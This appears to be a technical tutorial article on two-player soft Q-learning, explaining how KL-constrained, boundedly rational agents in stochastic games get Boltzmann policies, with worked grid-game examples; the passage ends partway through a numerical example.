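# Soft Q-Learning for Two-Player Stochastic Games with Boundedly Rational Agents

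## Two-player stochastic games and limited rationality

Two-player soft Q-learning is a method for computing how two agents behave in a shared environment when neither can optimise perfectly. It combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, with game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018) introduced the method in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, with video games in mind. Each agent has a default behaviour and is penalised for departing from it, and a separate parameter for each agent sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting behaviour has a Boltzmann form, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its payoff.

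### States, joint actions and values

A two-player stochastic game is always in one of finitely many states. Both agents see the state, then choose their actions simultaneously. In each state, the pair of actions, called the joint action, determines a reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Those probabilities make up the transition function. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model. Littman brought it to reinforcement learning under the name "Markov game" in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* regretted not having used the older name. The Markov decision process, the usual one-agent model in reinforcement learning, is a stochastic game in which the second agent has only one action in every state, and a matrix game such as rock, paper, scissors is a stochastic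 game with only one state.

A two-by-two grid is enough to show all the parts of the game. The player starts in the bottom-left cell and the opponent in the top-right. Each can step into either of the two remaining cells. The top-left cell holds an object worth 3 to the player, and the bottom-right cell holds one worth 2. If the agents step into different cells, the player picks up the object in its cell and the game ends. If they try to enter the same cell, both stay where they were, the reward is 0, and they choose again. Grau-Moya and colleagues use a similar blocking rule in a larger grid.

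Because a game may go on for a long time, later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.8 an object worth 3 is worth 2.4 after one collision. Littman points out that γ can also be the probability that the game continues after each move. Shapley's original games had a chance of stopping at every step, which keeps the expected payoff finite, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* notes. Without discounting, some games have no optimal policy, because it is always better to put off a risky move a little longer.

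A policy gives, for each state, a probability for each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and a mixed policy spreads it over several. The value V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from state s onwards, given the policies of both agents. The Q-function goes one step finer and records what each joint action is worth:

$$Q(s,a,o)=R(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,o)\,V(s').$$

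Here a is the player's action, o the opponent's action, R the reward and T the transition function. In a one-agent problem, the Q-function does not depend on o, so an agent that knows the Q-function can pick the action with the highest Q-value. With two agents, the player cannot do this because it does not know which action the opponent will choose.

For each state, the Q-values form a table with the player's actions as rows and the opponent's as columns. This table is the stage game, a one-shot matrix game whose entries include future rewards. In the grid, V is the value of the starting position, and a collision is worth 0.8V because it returns both agents to it one step later.

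| | Opponent goes top-left | Opponent goes bottom-right |
|---|---|---|
| Player goes top-left | 0.8V | 3 |
| Player goes bottom-right | 2 | 0.8V |

### Opposed interests, shared interests and the need to randomise

The table does not specify the opponent's objective. In a team game both agents maximise the same reward, while in a zero-sum game the player maximises it and the opponent minimises it.

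In the team version of the grid, the opponent steps to the bottom-right and the player collects the 3, so the value is 3 and neither agent has any reason to randomise.

In the zero-sum version, every deterministic policy fails. If the player always heads for the top-left, an opponent that has noticed will step there every turn, and the two will collide forever and score a total of 0. Always heading for the bottom-right does no better. Littman designed a simplified soccer game on a 4×5 grid around the same difficulty. In one position, a clever defender can block any fixed choice by the attacker indefinitely, and only a random choice between standing still and moving south guarantees an opening. But in games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, each side has seen the other's last move, and some deterministic policy does as well as the best mixed one.

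Let p be the probability that the player goes top-left. The player expects 0.8V·p + 2(1 − p) against an opponent that goes top-left and 3p + 0.8V·(1 − p) against one that goes bottom-right. The opponent will choose the move that gives the player less, so the player does best by making the two expectations equal. Both then equal V, which gives p = 1/4 and V = 1.875. By the same reasoning, the opponent goes top-left three times in four. The player tries for the larger prize only a quarter of the time because the opponent usually guards it.

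This V is the minimax value, the most that the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

The opponent can hold the player to exactly the value that the player can guarantee, so the order in which the two policies are optimised does not matter. John von Neumann proved this for matrix games. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) states that it holds more generally when the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximiser's strategy and convex in the minimiser's. These conditions matter later because a penalty for departing from a default policy adds a nonlinear term to the payoff.

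Shapley extended the result from single matrix games to stochastic games by showing that every discounted zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value, and that both agents have optimal policies that are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. The state values are the only solution of the equations that set each state's value equal to the minimax value of its stage game. We can compute them by guessing V, using it to fill in each state's stage game, solving that game, and repeating with the result as the new V. Starting from V = 0, the grid yields 1.20, then 1.65, 1.80 and 1.85, and converges to 1.875. Soft Q-learning uses the same loop but solves the stage game differently.

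The pair of mixed policies in the grid is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one. Nash also noted that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the same payoffs, while those of other games may not. In the team version of the grid, the payoffs differ. If the opponent always steps to the top-left and the player to the bottom-right, they earn 2. This is an equilibrium because either agent would cause a collision by switching alone, but both would prefer the equilibrium worth 3.

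### Agents that cannot optimise

Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, note that equilibrium play assumes both agents know the environment perfectly and act rationally. In a game with many states, finding a maximum or minimum over all policies is extremely hard, and people do it only approximately.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had a more practical objection to video game opponents that optimise, which is that people soon lose interest in an adversary they cannot beat. In their test environment, a 5×6 grid with one object to collect, a perfectly rational adversary can always keep the player from reaching the object. Game designers already knew the problem. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, by Hunicke and Chapman, describes a system built on the premise that games bore people when too easy and frustrate them when too hard. The system, Hamlet,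 ran inside the shooter Half-Life and estimated when a player was about to run out of health. It was meant to respond by supplying health packs or making enemies less accurate. Hunicke and Chapman had not yet tried it on a sample of players, so their support for the premise comes from design experience rather than measurements of enjoyment. Hamlet adjusts supplies and enemy strength, whereas the 2018 method adjusts how well the opponent chooses its actions and therefore needs a model in which the quality of those choices can be controlled.

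"Bounded rationality" usually means decision-making with limited resources, but the term covers several theories. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) lists some of them. One accepts any policy close enough to the best, another restricts the complexity of the agent's program, and a third gives up on optimality and studies simple rules of thumb. In the information-theoretic version, the relevant one here, the agent starts with a reference policy ρ, the distribution over actions it follows when it makes no effort, and has a limited capacity to move away from ρ towards a better policy.

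Ortega and colleagues justify the penalty for moving away from the reference policy by modelling deliberation as a search. The agent draws actions at random from its reference policy until it finds one that is good enough. If each draw succeeds with probability q, the search takes 1/q draws on average. They require a penalty that depends only on q, rises as q falls, and adds up when one search narrows the result of another. Only a constant multiple of log(1/q) meets these requirements. For example, if only one of eight equally likely actions is good enough, the search takes eight draws on average and the penalty is log 8 times that constant.

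The model of limited rationality seems best read as a description of an agent's behaviour, not necessarily of what goes on inside the agent. An agent that weighed the payoff of an action against the effort of thinking about it would face a new optimisation problem, usually harder than the first, and the effort of solving that problem would be left out. Ortega and colleagues accept that this refutes the idea that the agent itself does the weighing. In their account, the agent simply tries to maximise its payoff, runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee, and acts on the best policy it has so far. To an outside observer, it looks like an agent that trades payoff against effort.

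### Measuring the departure

The measure of how far a policy π has moved from the reference ρ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Take the player in the grid, with a reference policy that chooses each cell half the time. The minimax policy chooses the top-left with probability 1/4 and the bottom-right with probability 3/4. Its divergence is

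$$\tfrac14\log\frac{1/4}{1/2}+\tfrac34\log\frac{3/4}{1/2}=-0.173+0.304=0.131\ \text{nats}.$$

The KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.693 nats, for a policy that always chooses the same cell, and zero for the reference itself. It rises steeply as a policy approaches certainty. The order of the arguments also matters, and with π and ρ swapped the figure is 0.144.

The KL divergence depends on the default policy as much as on the policy the player adopts. A player whose default already mixed actions one to three would incur no penalty for minimax play, however hard that mix might be to discover. Grau-Moya and colleagues use a uniform reference for both agents, making every action equally likely by default. The KL term then penalises predictability, because the divergence equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness. Savas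 and colleagues reward entropy directly, but interpret it as a hedge for an agent whose model of its environment may be wrong. The same formula can therefore describe an agent that has little capacity or one that has little trust in what it knows, and it may not be possible to tell which from behaviour alone.

For a single agent, Grau-Moya and colleagues model limited capacity as a cap of C nats on the expected discounted sum of KL divergences over the whole game, and they give each of the two agents a constraint of this kind. Time, memory and attention could all limit a person playing a game, and Ortega and colleagues call it their central assumption that one parameter can stand for all of them. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends KL divergence as a proxy on the ground that the use of any resource must grow with the amount of information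 processed. This is a reason to expect more effort to go with more divergence, but it does not show that real effort rises in proportion to nats.

For one agent in a fixed environment, a larger budget in nats should bring more reward. With two agents, the effect depends on both budgets, as the extreme cases in the zero-sum grid show. The entries give the player's expected return. An agent "without limits" plays as well as possible against the other agent.

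| | Opponent keeps to its default | Opponent without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps to its default | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Player without limits | 2.50 | 1.88 |

The unlimited player also has to play differently in the two columns. Against an opponent that effectively tosses a coin, the best policy is to go top-left every time, which uses 0.693 nats a turn. Against an unlimited opponent that policy earns nothing, and the best policy is the one-to-three mix, which uses 0.131 nats. So how a player should use a limited budget depends on how well the opponent chooses, and an opponent with a limited budget faces the same problem. The other agent may also be a partner rather than an adversary. The question is then what policies the two agents follow, and what the game is worth, when each is limited in how far it can depart from its default.

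## How a KL constraint produces a Boltzmann policy

For one agent in a fixed environment, an exact formula gives the policy that maximizes expected payoff under a limit on KL divergence from a default policy. The agent multiplies each action's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, then rescales the results to sum to one. The two-player method builds on the same formula.

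### From a budget to a price

Grau-Moya and colleagues write the one-agent problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]\le C.$$

The factor γ discounts the KL divergence, measured in nats, just as it discounts rewards. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) justifies this by interpreting γ as the probability that the task continues after each step, so that both discounted sums become expected totals until the task ends. The limit C applies to the average over all possible courses of play, so an agent that passes through several states calling for a large divergence does not have to reduce its divergence later to compensate.

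The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a price. The agent may now choose any policy, but it pays 1/β units of reward for every nat:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t)-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

If the Lagrange multiplier on the KL divergence is too small, the agent's policy exceeds the limit C, and if it is too large, the divergence stays below C. Suppose that for some multiplier, the policy with the highest penalized return has a divergence of exactly C. Then no other policy within the limit can have a higher return, because its penalty would be no larger and its penalized return would therefore be higher too. Such a multiplier exists because the return is linear, and the KL divergence convex, in the discounted frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action.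 The exception is when C is large enough to allow a policy that is optimal without any constraint. The multiplier is then zero and β is infinite.

The number β is the inverse temperature. Ortega and colleagues describe it as setting the exchange rate between information and utility. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) plots the solutions as a curve of the best attainable payoff against the amount of information processing. The slope at each point is 1/β, the rate at which the best attainable payoff rises with more information processing.

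### Solving a single decision

Take one state with known payoffs Q(a). The agent has to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

One could differentiate this and set the result to zero, but Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a shorter proof that starts from the answer. Define the Boltzmann policy

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\rho(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a}\rho(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)},$$

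and work out how far an arbitrary policy π is from it. Taking the logarithm of π* gives log ρ(a) + βQ(a) − log Z, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)+\log Z.$$

Dividing by β and rearranging puts the agent's objective on the left:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\frac1\beta\log Z-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

For positive β, only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the unique best policy. The objective there equals

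$$V=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a\rho(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)},$$

which is the soft value, the best expected payoff after subtracting the information cost. The formula for the policy can then be written as π*(a) = ρ(a)exp(β(Q(a) − V)). An action becomes more likely than it was by default exactly when its payoff is above the soft value.

Suppose there are two actions with payoffs 1 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 2. The weights are ½e² = 3.695 and ½, which sum to 4.195, so the agent takes the better action with probability 0.881 and the other with probability 0.119. The divergence from the reference is 0.328 nats, and the penalty is half a unit of reward per nat. The soft value is therefore 0.881 − 0.164 = 0.717, which equals ½ log 4.195. An agent that always took the better action would earn 1 but diverge by 0.693 nats, leaving 0.653 after the penalty. Following the reference would incur no penalty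 and earn 0.5.

The agent can behave this way without calculating an exponential for every action. In the random search that Ortega and colleagues use to justify the penalty, it can accept each draw with probability exp(β(Q(a) − Q_max)), where Q_max is the highest payoff. The accepted action then has exactly the Boltzmann distribution. In the example, the search takes 1.76 draws on average. The logarithm of 1.76 is 0.566, which exceeds the KL divergence of 0.328 nats by β times the average payoff that the agent gives up by sometimes taking the worse action. So even in this idealised search, the KL divergence alone does not determine how long the agent deliberates.

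### What β does at its extremes

Changing β in the same example gives the following results.

| β | Probability of the better action | KL in nats | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.328 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The formula for V divides by β, so its value at β = 0 is defined as a limit. When β is small, exp(βQ(a)) is close to 1 + βQ(a), so the sum is close to 1 + βΣρ(a)Q(a). As β goes to 0, the logarithm of the sum divided by β therefore approaches Σρ(a)Q(a), the expected payoff under the reference policy.

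When β is large, the biggest exponential dominates the sum. If a* is a best action, the sum is at least ρ(a*)exp(βQ(a*)) and at most exp(βQ(a*)), which gives

$$\max_a Q(a)-\frac1\beta\log\frac{1}{\rho(a^*)}\ \le\ V\ \le\ \max_a Q(a).$$

As β grows, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum, and with a uniform reference the gap is at most log|A|/β, where |A| is the number of actions. If several actions are tied for best, the limiting policy divides its probability among them in proportion to ρ. An action with zero probability under ρ remains impossible at every β, so ρ must give positive probability to every action the agent might need.

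With a negative β, the same expressions describe an agent that minimises the payoff, which is how the two-player method represents an adversary. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, call the extreme case perfectly "anti-rational". At β = −2, the expected payoff is 0.119. The soft value is higher, at 0.283, because the information cost is added to the payoff that the agent is minimising.

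### Many states and the soft Bellman operator

In a task with many states, an action's payoff includes what the agent can expect afterwards. Both future rewards and future information costs affect the present choice only through the soft value of the next state, so the one-step solution applies in every state:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a\rho(a|s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

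Q(s,a) excludes the current step's information cost because it describes what happens after the agent has chosen a. The one-agent Q-function in Grau-Moya and colleagues lacks the factor γ, which looks like a misprint, since their two-player version has it.

These equations define Q in terms of V and V in terms of Q, so the loop that solved the grid game also applies, with the soft value in place of the minimax value. The soft Bellman operator performs one round of this loop, turning an old Q into a new one.

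The loop converges because each round brings any two guesses closer together. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. If two Q-functions differ by at most ε in every entry, adding ε to every entry of the second makes it at least as large as the first everywhere. This multiplies each exponential by exp(βε), so after the logarithm and the division by β, the soft value rises by exactly ε. Hence the soft values of the original two functions differ by at most ε, and after discounting, the new Q-functions differ by at most γε. An operator with this property is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.8, ten rounds reduce the largest error to at most about 11% of its initial size.

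The proof carries over to other penalties on the policy, because adding ε to every Q-value adds ε to the payoff of every policy and leaves the penalties unchanged. Mai and Jaillet (2020) describe this general class in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, and *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses it for agents that cannot observe the whole state. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) obtains a contraction and a Boltzmann policy weighted by a reference policy when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The advantage of KL divergence is therefore the simple formula it gives for the policy, since other penalties also give convergence.

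The value of each state must include the information cost. If the agent chooses actions with the Boltzmann policy but values each state at the plain average Σπ(a)Q(a), without subtracting the KL term, a change in payoff can change the value by more than the payoff itself changed. In the example with β = 2, raising the better payoff from 1 to 1.1 increases the average from 0.881 to 0.990, because the agent also becomes more likely to take the better action. The soft value rises by only 0.089. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, built a task with two states and two actions in which the averaging rule has two fixed points. At β = 16.55 and γ = 0.98, the standard learning rule SARSA, which updates Q towards the value of the action that the agent takes next, moved back and forth between them without converging. With the soft value in place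 of the average, the fixed point was unique and the updates moved quickly towards it. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) nevertheless reports that the averaging rule improved the test scores of deep Q-networks, which store Q in a neural network, so the rule can work well in practice even without a guarantee of a unique fixed point.

### Boltzmann exploration is a different method

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a Boltzmann policy only to try out different actions while learning. They compute the ordinary Q-function, which assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, and then choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Soft Q-learning uses a policy of the same form, but its Q-function also accounts for the KL penalty at later steps.

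Boltzmann exploration with ordinary Q-values and soft Q-learning can favor different actions. For example, an agent chooses between a room with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a room with two actions worth 0.9 each, with no discounting, β = 2 and a uniform reference policy. The ordinary Q-values for entering the rooms are 1 and 0.9, so under Boltzmann exploration the agent enters the first room 55% of the time. Once inside, it chooses the better action with probability 0.881, so its expected reward is 0.881, less than the 0.9 it would get in the second room. The soft values of the rooms are 0.717 and 0.9, so under soft Q-learning the agent enters the second room 59% of the time.

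Fox and colleagues observed the same effect on a larger scale. Their agent crossed a grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall. Early in training, it preferred longer paths well away from the edge. Beside the cliff, the agent has to rule out the downward move, which takes a lot of information, whereas a random step in the open does little harm. Haarnoja and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of entropy, noting that Boltzmann exploration randomises at the current step but does not steer the agent towards states where it can act randomly later without much loss.

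### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Haarnoja and colleagues reward the entropy of the policy instead of penalising its distance from a reference. This method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, is closely related to the case of a uniform ρ. Because the KL divergence is then log|A| − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy,

$$R-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=R+\frac1\beta H(\pi)-\frac{\log|A|}{\beta}.$$

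The two objectives differ by a constant at every step. In the example, this constant is 0.347, which raises the soft value from 0.717 to 1.063 under the entropy bonus. That value exceeds the largest available payoff, so it can no longer be interpreted as a payoff minus the effort.

The constant leaves the policy unchanged if every state has the same number of actions and the task never ends. If the task can end, the constant may change the policy. For example, suppose an agent can stop or wait on each turn, with no reward for either. With β = 2 and γ = 0.8, it waits half the time under the KL penalty. Under the entropy bonus it waits about three-quarters of the time, because every extra turn brings another chance to collect the bonus. In the grid game from earlier, a collision likewise prolongs the task.

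If the reference policy ρ gives every action some probability, the KL penalty is exactly equivalent to an entropy bonus with (1/β)log ρ(a|s) added to the reward. This fits Mai and Jaillet's definition of equivalence, which allows the rewards of two models to differ by a fixed amount for each state and action. They also prove that an entropy-regularised agent behaves identically to one that always maximises rewards containing random Gumbel-distributed noise. A Boltzmann pattern in someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that limited information processing caused it, which is a problem when the model is applied to people.

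### A fixed β and a fixed budget

For any one task, each budget too small for optimal play corresponds to a value of β. When the task changes, holding β fixed and holding the budget fixed give different predictions. The table compares an agent with β = 2 to one with a budget of 0.328 nats per decision, both with a uniform reference.

| Payoffs | Better action at β = 2 | Nats at β = 2 | Better action with 0.328 nats | β implied by 0.328 nats |
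|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.881 | 20 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.881 | 2 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.998 | 0.676 | 0.881 | 0.67 |

The agent with a fixed β uses more information where the payoffs differ more, while the agent with a fixed budget chooses equally well whether the stakes are large or small. The fixed-budget agent's β falls as the stakes rise, so someone who estimated β from its choices in one game would predict the wrong behaviour in a game with different stakes. The value of β also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by ten.

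Whether β varies by state depends on whether the KL budget covers a single decision or the whole task. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) begins with a cap on the KL divergence in a single state. If such a cap applied in every state, each state would generally need its own β. A budget for the whole task gives one β for all states, because an agent that could gain more reward per extra nat in one state than in another would do better to shift some of its budget there. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* likewise uses one β across different situations when the limit applies to the average KL divergence.

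Suppose the first and last rows of the table occur equally often. An agent with β = 2 in both uses 0.340 nats on average and earns 1.52. An agent limited to 0.340 nats on every decision earns only 1.37, since it uses half its information on choices that hardly matter. A limit on each decision may still be the better model of a player who has a few seconds for each move and cannot save time from an easy move for a hard one.

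Grau-Moya and colleagues introduce their method with a limit on KL divergence over the whole task, but then treat β as a parameter the designer chooses freely. Each agent therefore has a fixed β, and its KL divergence in nats depends on the game and the other agent's behaviour.

### Where the method came from

*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) proposed the trade-off between utility and information as a model of agents with limited resources. Ortega and Braun developed it from a physical analogy, in which a piston pushes a molecule that moves freely in a box into a fraction p of the volume. At constant temperature, the work needed is proportional to log(1/p), which also measures the information gained about the molecule's position. The terms "temperature" and "free energy", a common name for the objective, come from this analogy. But the analogy does not determine how to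 convert nats of information into utility for a real decision-maker. Ortega and Braun allow different conversion factors for turning over a coin and turning round a train, and a person's β likewise has to be estimated from data.

Fox and colleagues had a different purpose. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to pick out actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Their method, G-learning, replaces the maximum with the soft value. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, the agent updates its estimate by

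$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where η is the learning rate. (They work with costs, so their signs are reversed.) They start with a low β, so that the agent relies mostly on its reference policy while the estimates are poor, and raise it steadily as data accumulate. On an 8×8 grid with noisy costs, G-learning had less bias and smaller errors than Q-learning and several of its variants, and learned better policies, over 100 runs of each method. Fox and colleagues chose the rate of increase from preliminary runs on each task, which gave G-learning some tuning that plain Q-learning does not need. Here the information penalty is a temporary aid for an agent that is supposed to end up optimal. Success at this task does not show that the penalty describes real limits on reasoning.

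Haarnoja and colleagues gave soft Q-learning its best-known form. They used an entropy bonus so that robots would learn several good ways of doing a task instead of settling early on one. Their policies are "energy-based", meaning that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy, which here is −βQ. A robot's actions are continuous, so the sum in the soft value becomes an integral that a program usually cannot compute exactly. They estimated the integral from sampled actions and trained a second neural network to draw actions from approximately the policy's distribution. In simulations with swimming and walking robots, the method improved exploration, and the learned policies were good starting points for more specific skills. When fine-tuning for one such skill, they quickly lowered the temperature to make the behaviour nearly deterministic. Grau-Moya and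 colleagues avoid the need for sampling by assuming a small set of discrete actions, over which a program can compute the soft value exactly.

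## The two-player soft Q-learning algorithm

Two-player soft Q-learning uses a single objective that includes an information cost for each agent. The player maximises this objective, while the opponent maximises or minimises it depending on the sign of its inverse temperature β_op. Both agents derive their Boltzmann policies from the same table of Q-values.

### One objective with two information costs

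Grau-Moya and colleagues begin with two limits, one on each agent's expected discounted KL divergence from its own reference policy. As in the one-agent problem, Lagrange multipliers turn the limits into prices per nat. The value of a pair of policies is then

$$V^{\pi_{pl},\pi_{op}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t,o_t)-\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\log\frac{\pi_{pl}(a_t|s_t)}{\rho_{pl}(a_t|s_t)}-\frac{1}{\beta_{op}}\log\frac{\pi_{op}(o_t|s_t)}{\rho_{op}(o_t|s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

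The player's β_pl is positive, so its information cost lowers the total it tries to raise. This also holds for an opponent with a positive β_op. An opponent with a negative β_op tries to lower the total, and its information cost raises the total, as it did for the one-agent minimiser. The same expression therefore penalises both helpful and hostile opponents for departing from ρ_op.

Grau-Moya and colleagues write "ext", for extremum, for an operator that means max when β_op is positive and min when it is negative. They then define the best soft value of a state twice, with the two optimisations in opposite orders:

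$$V^*_{pl}(s)=\max_{\pi_{pl}}\operatorname*{ext}_{\pi_{op}}V^{\pi_{pl},\pi_{op}}(s),\qquad V^*_{op}(s)=\operatorname*{ext}_{\pi_{op}}\max_{\pi_{pl}}V^{\pi_{pl},\pi_{op}}(s).$$

The operator comes from earlier single-agent work. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, the agent does not fully trust its model of the environment. The second optimisation shifts the agent's beliefs towards the worst case if the parameter is negative and towards the best case if it is positive. The 2018 method keeps the mathematics but replaces the shifted beliefs with an opponent.

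### Averaging out the other agent's action

A Boltzmann policy needs one payoff for each of the agent's actions, but the Q-function has one for each pair of actions. Suppose the Q-values in some state are

| | Opponent: column 1 | Opponent: column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player: row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Player: row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Row 1 is worth 2 or −1 to the player, depending on a choice it cannot see. It could use the lower figure, which would be right against a perfect adversary, or the higher one, which would be right with a perfect partner. Against an opponent that picks columns at random, the average of 0.5 would be right. The method uses a soft average that covers all of these cases:

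$$Q_{pl}(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta_{op}}\log\sum_{o}\rho_{op}(o|s)\,e^{\beta_{op}Q(s,a,o)},$$

$$Q_{op}(s,o)=\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\log\sum_{a}\rho_{pl}(a|s)\,e^{\beta_{pl}Q(s,a,o)}.$$

The first line is the one-agent soft value applied to the opponent's choice, with the player's action held fixed. It contains the opponent's inverse temperature because a row's value to the player depends on how well the opponent chooses a column. The second line does the same for the opponent, with the player's inverse temperature. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the results certainty equivalents, meaning the guaranteed payoffs that an agent should value as highly as the uncertain ones.

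The limits for Q_pl follow from those of the one-agent formula.

| β_op | Opponent | Q_pl(s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Perfect adversary | Lowest Q(s,a,o) over the opponent's actions |
| Between −∞ and 0 | Limited adversary | Between the lowest and the average |
| 0 | Keeps to its reference policy | Average of Q(s,a,o) under ρ_op |
| Between 0 and +∞ | Limited partner | Between the average and the highest |
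| +∞ | Perfect partner | Highest Q(s,a,o) over the opponent's actions |

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, had already used these limits to unify several rules for searching decision trees. In the tree for a game like backgammon, the standard search rule takes a maximum where the agent moves, a minimum where an adversary moves and an average where the dice are rolled. Ortega and Braun replaced all three with the soft value and gave each branching point its own inverse temperature. They also interpreted the size of the inverse temperature as an amount of search, roughly the number of options an agent samples before keeping the best one if the inverse temperature is positive, or the worst one if it is negative.

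Grau-Moya and colleagues use the same continuity to connect zero-sum games and team games. If β_pl goes to +∞ and β_op to −∞, both information penalties vanish from the objective, leaving an ordinary zero-sum game. If both parameters go to +∞, the result is a team game. As β_op rises from −∞ to +∞, the opponent becomes a steadily weaker adversary, then acts at random, and then becomes a steadily better partner.

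### Policies and value

With one payoff per action, each agent's policy takes the usual form:

$$\pi_{pl}(a|s)=\frac{\rho_{pl}(a|s)\,e^{\beta_{pl}Q_{pl}(s,a)}}{Z_{pl}(s)},\qquad \pi_{op}(o|s)=\frac{\rho_{op}(o|s)\,e^{\beta_{op}Q_{op}(s,o)}}{Z_{op}(s)}.$$

Each Z is the normalising sum, as before. The formulas are the same whether ext means max or min, because a negative β_op automatically gives more probability to actions with lower payoffs. The soft value of the state is

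$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\log\sum_a\rho_{pl}(a|s)\,e^{\beta_{pl}Q_{pl}(s,a)}.$$

Substituting the definition of Q_pl gives the nested formula, with a soft optimum over the opponent's actions inside a soft optimum over the player's:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta_{pl}}\log\sum_a\rho_{pl}(a|s)\Big(\sum_o\rho_{op}(o|s)\,e^{\beta_{op}Q(s,a,o)}\Big)^{\beta_{pl}/\beta_{op}}.$$

The inner sum treats each of the player's actions separately, so the formula may not suit agents that move simultaneously. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) describes a similar two-temperature nesting as "inherently asymmetric", with a leader and a follower.

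For the matrix above, take β_pl = 1, β_op = −1 and uniform reference policies. The player's two certainty equivalents are

$$Q_{pl}(\text{row 1})=-\log\big(\tfrac12e^{-2}+\tfrac12e^{1}\big)=-0.355,$$

$$Q_{pl}(\text{row 2})=-\log\big(\tfrac12e^{1}+\tfrac12e^{-1}\big)=-0.434.$$

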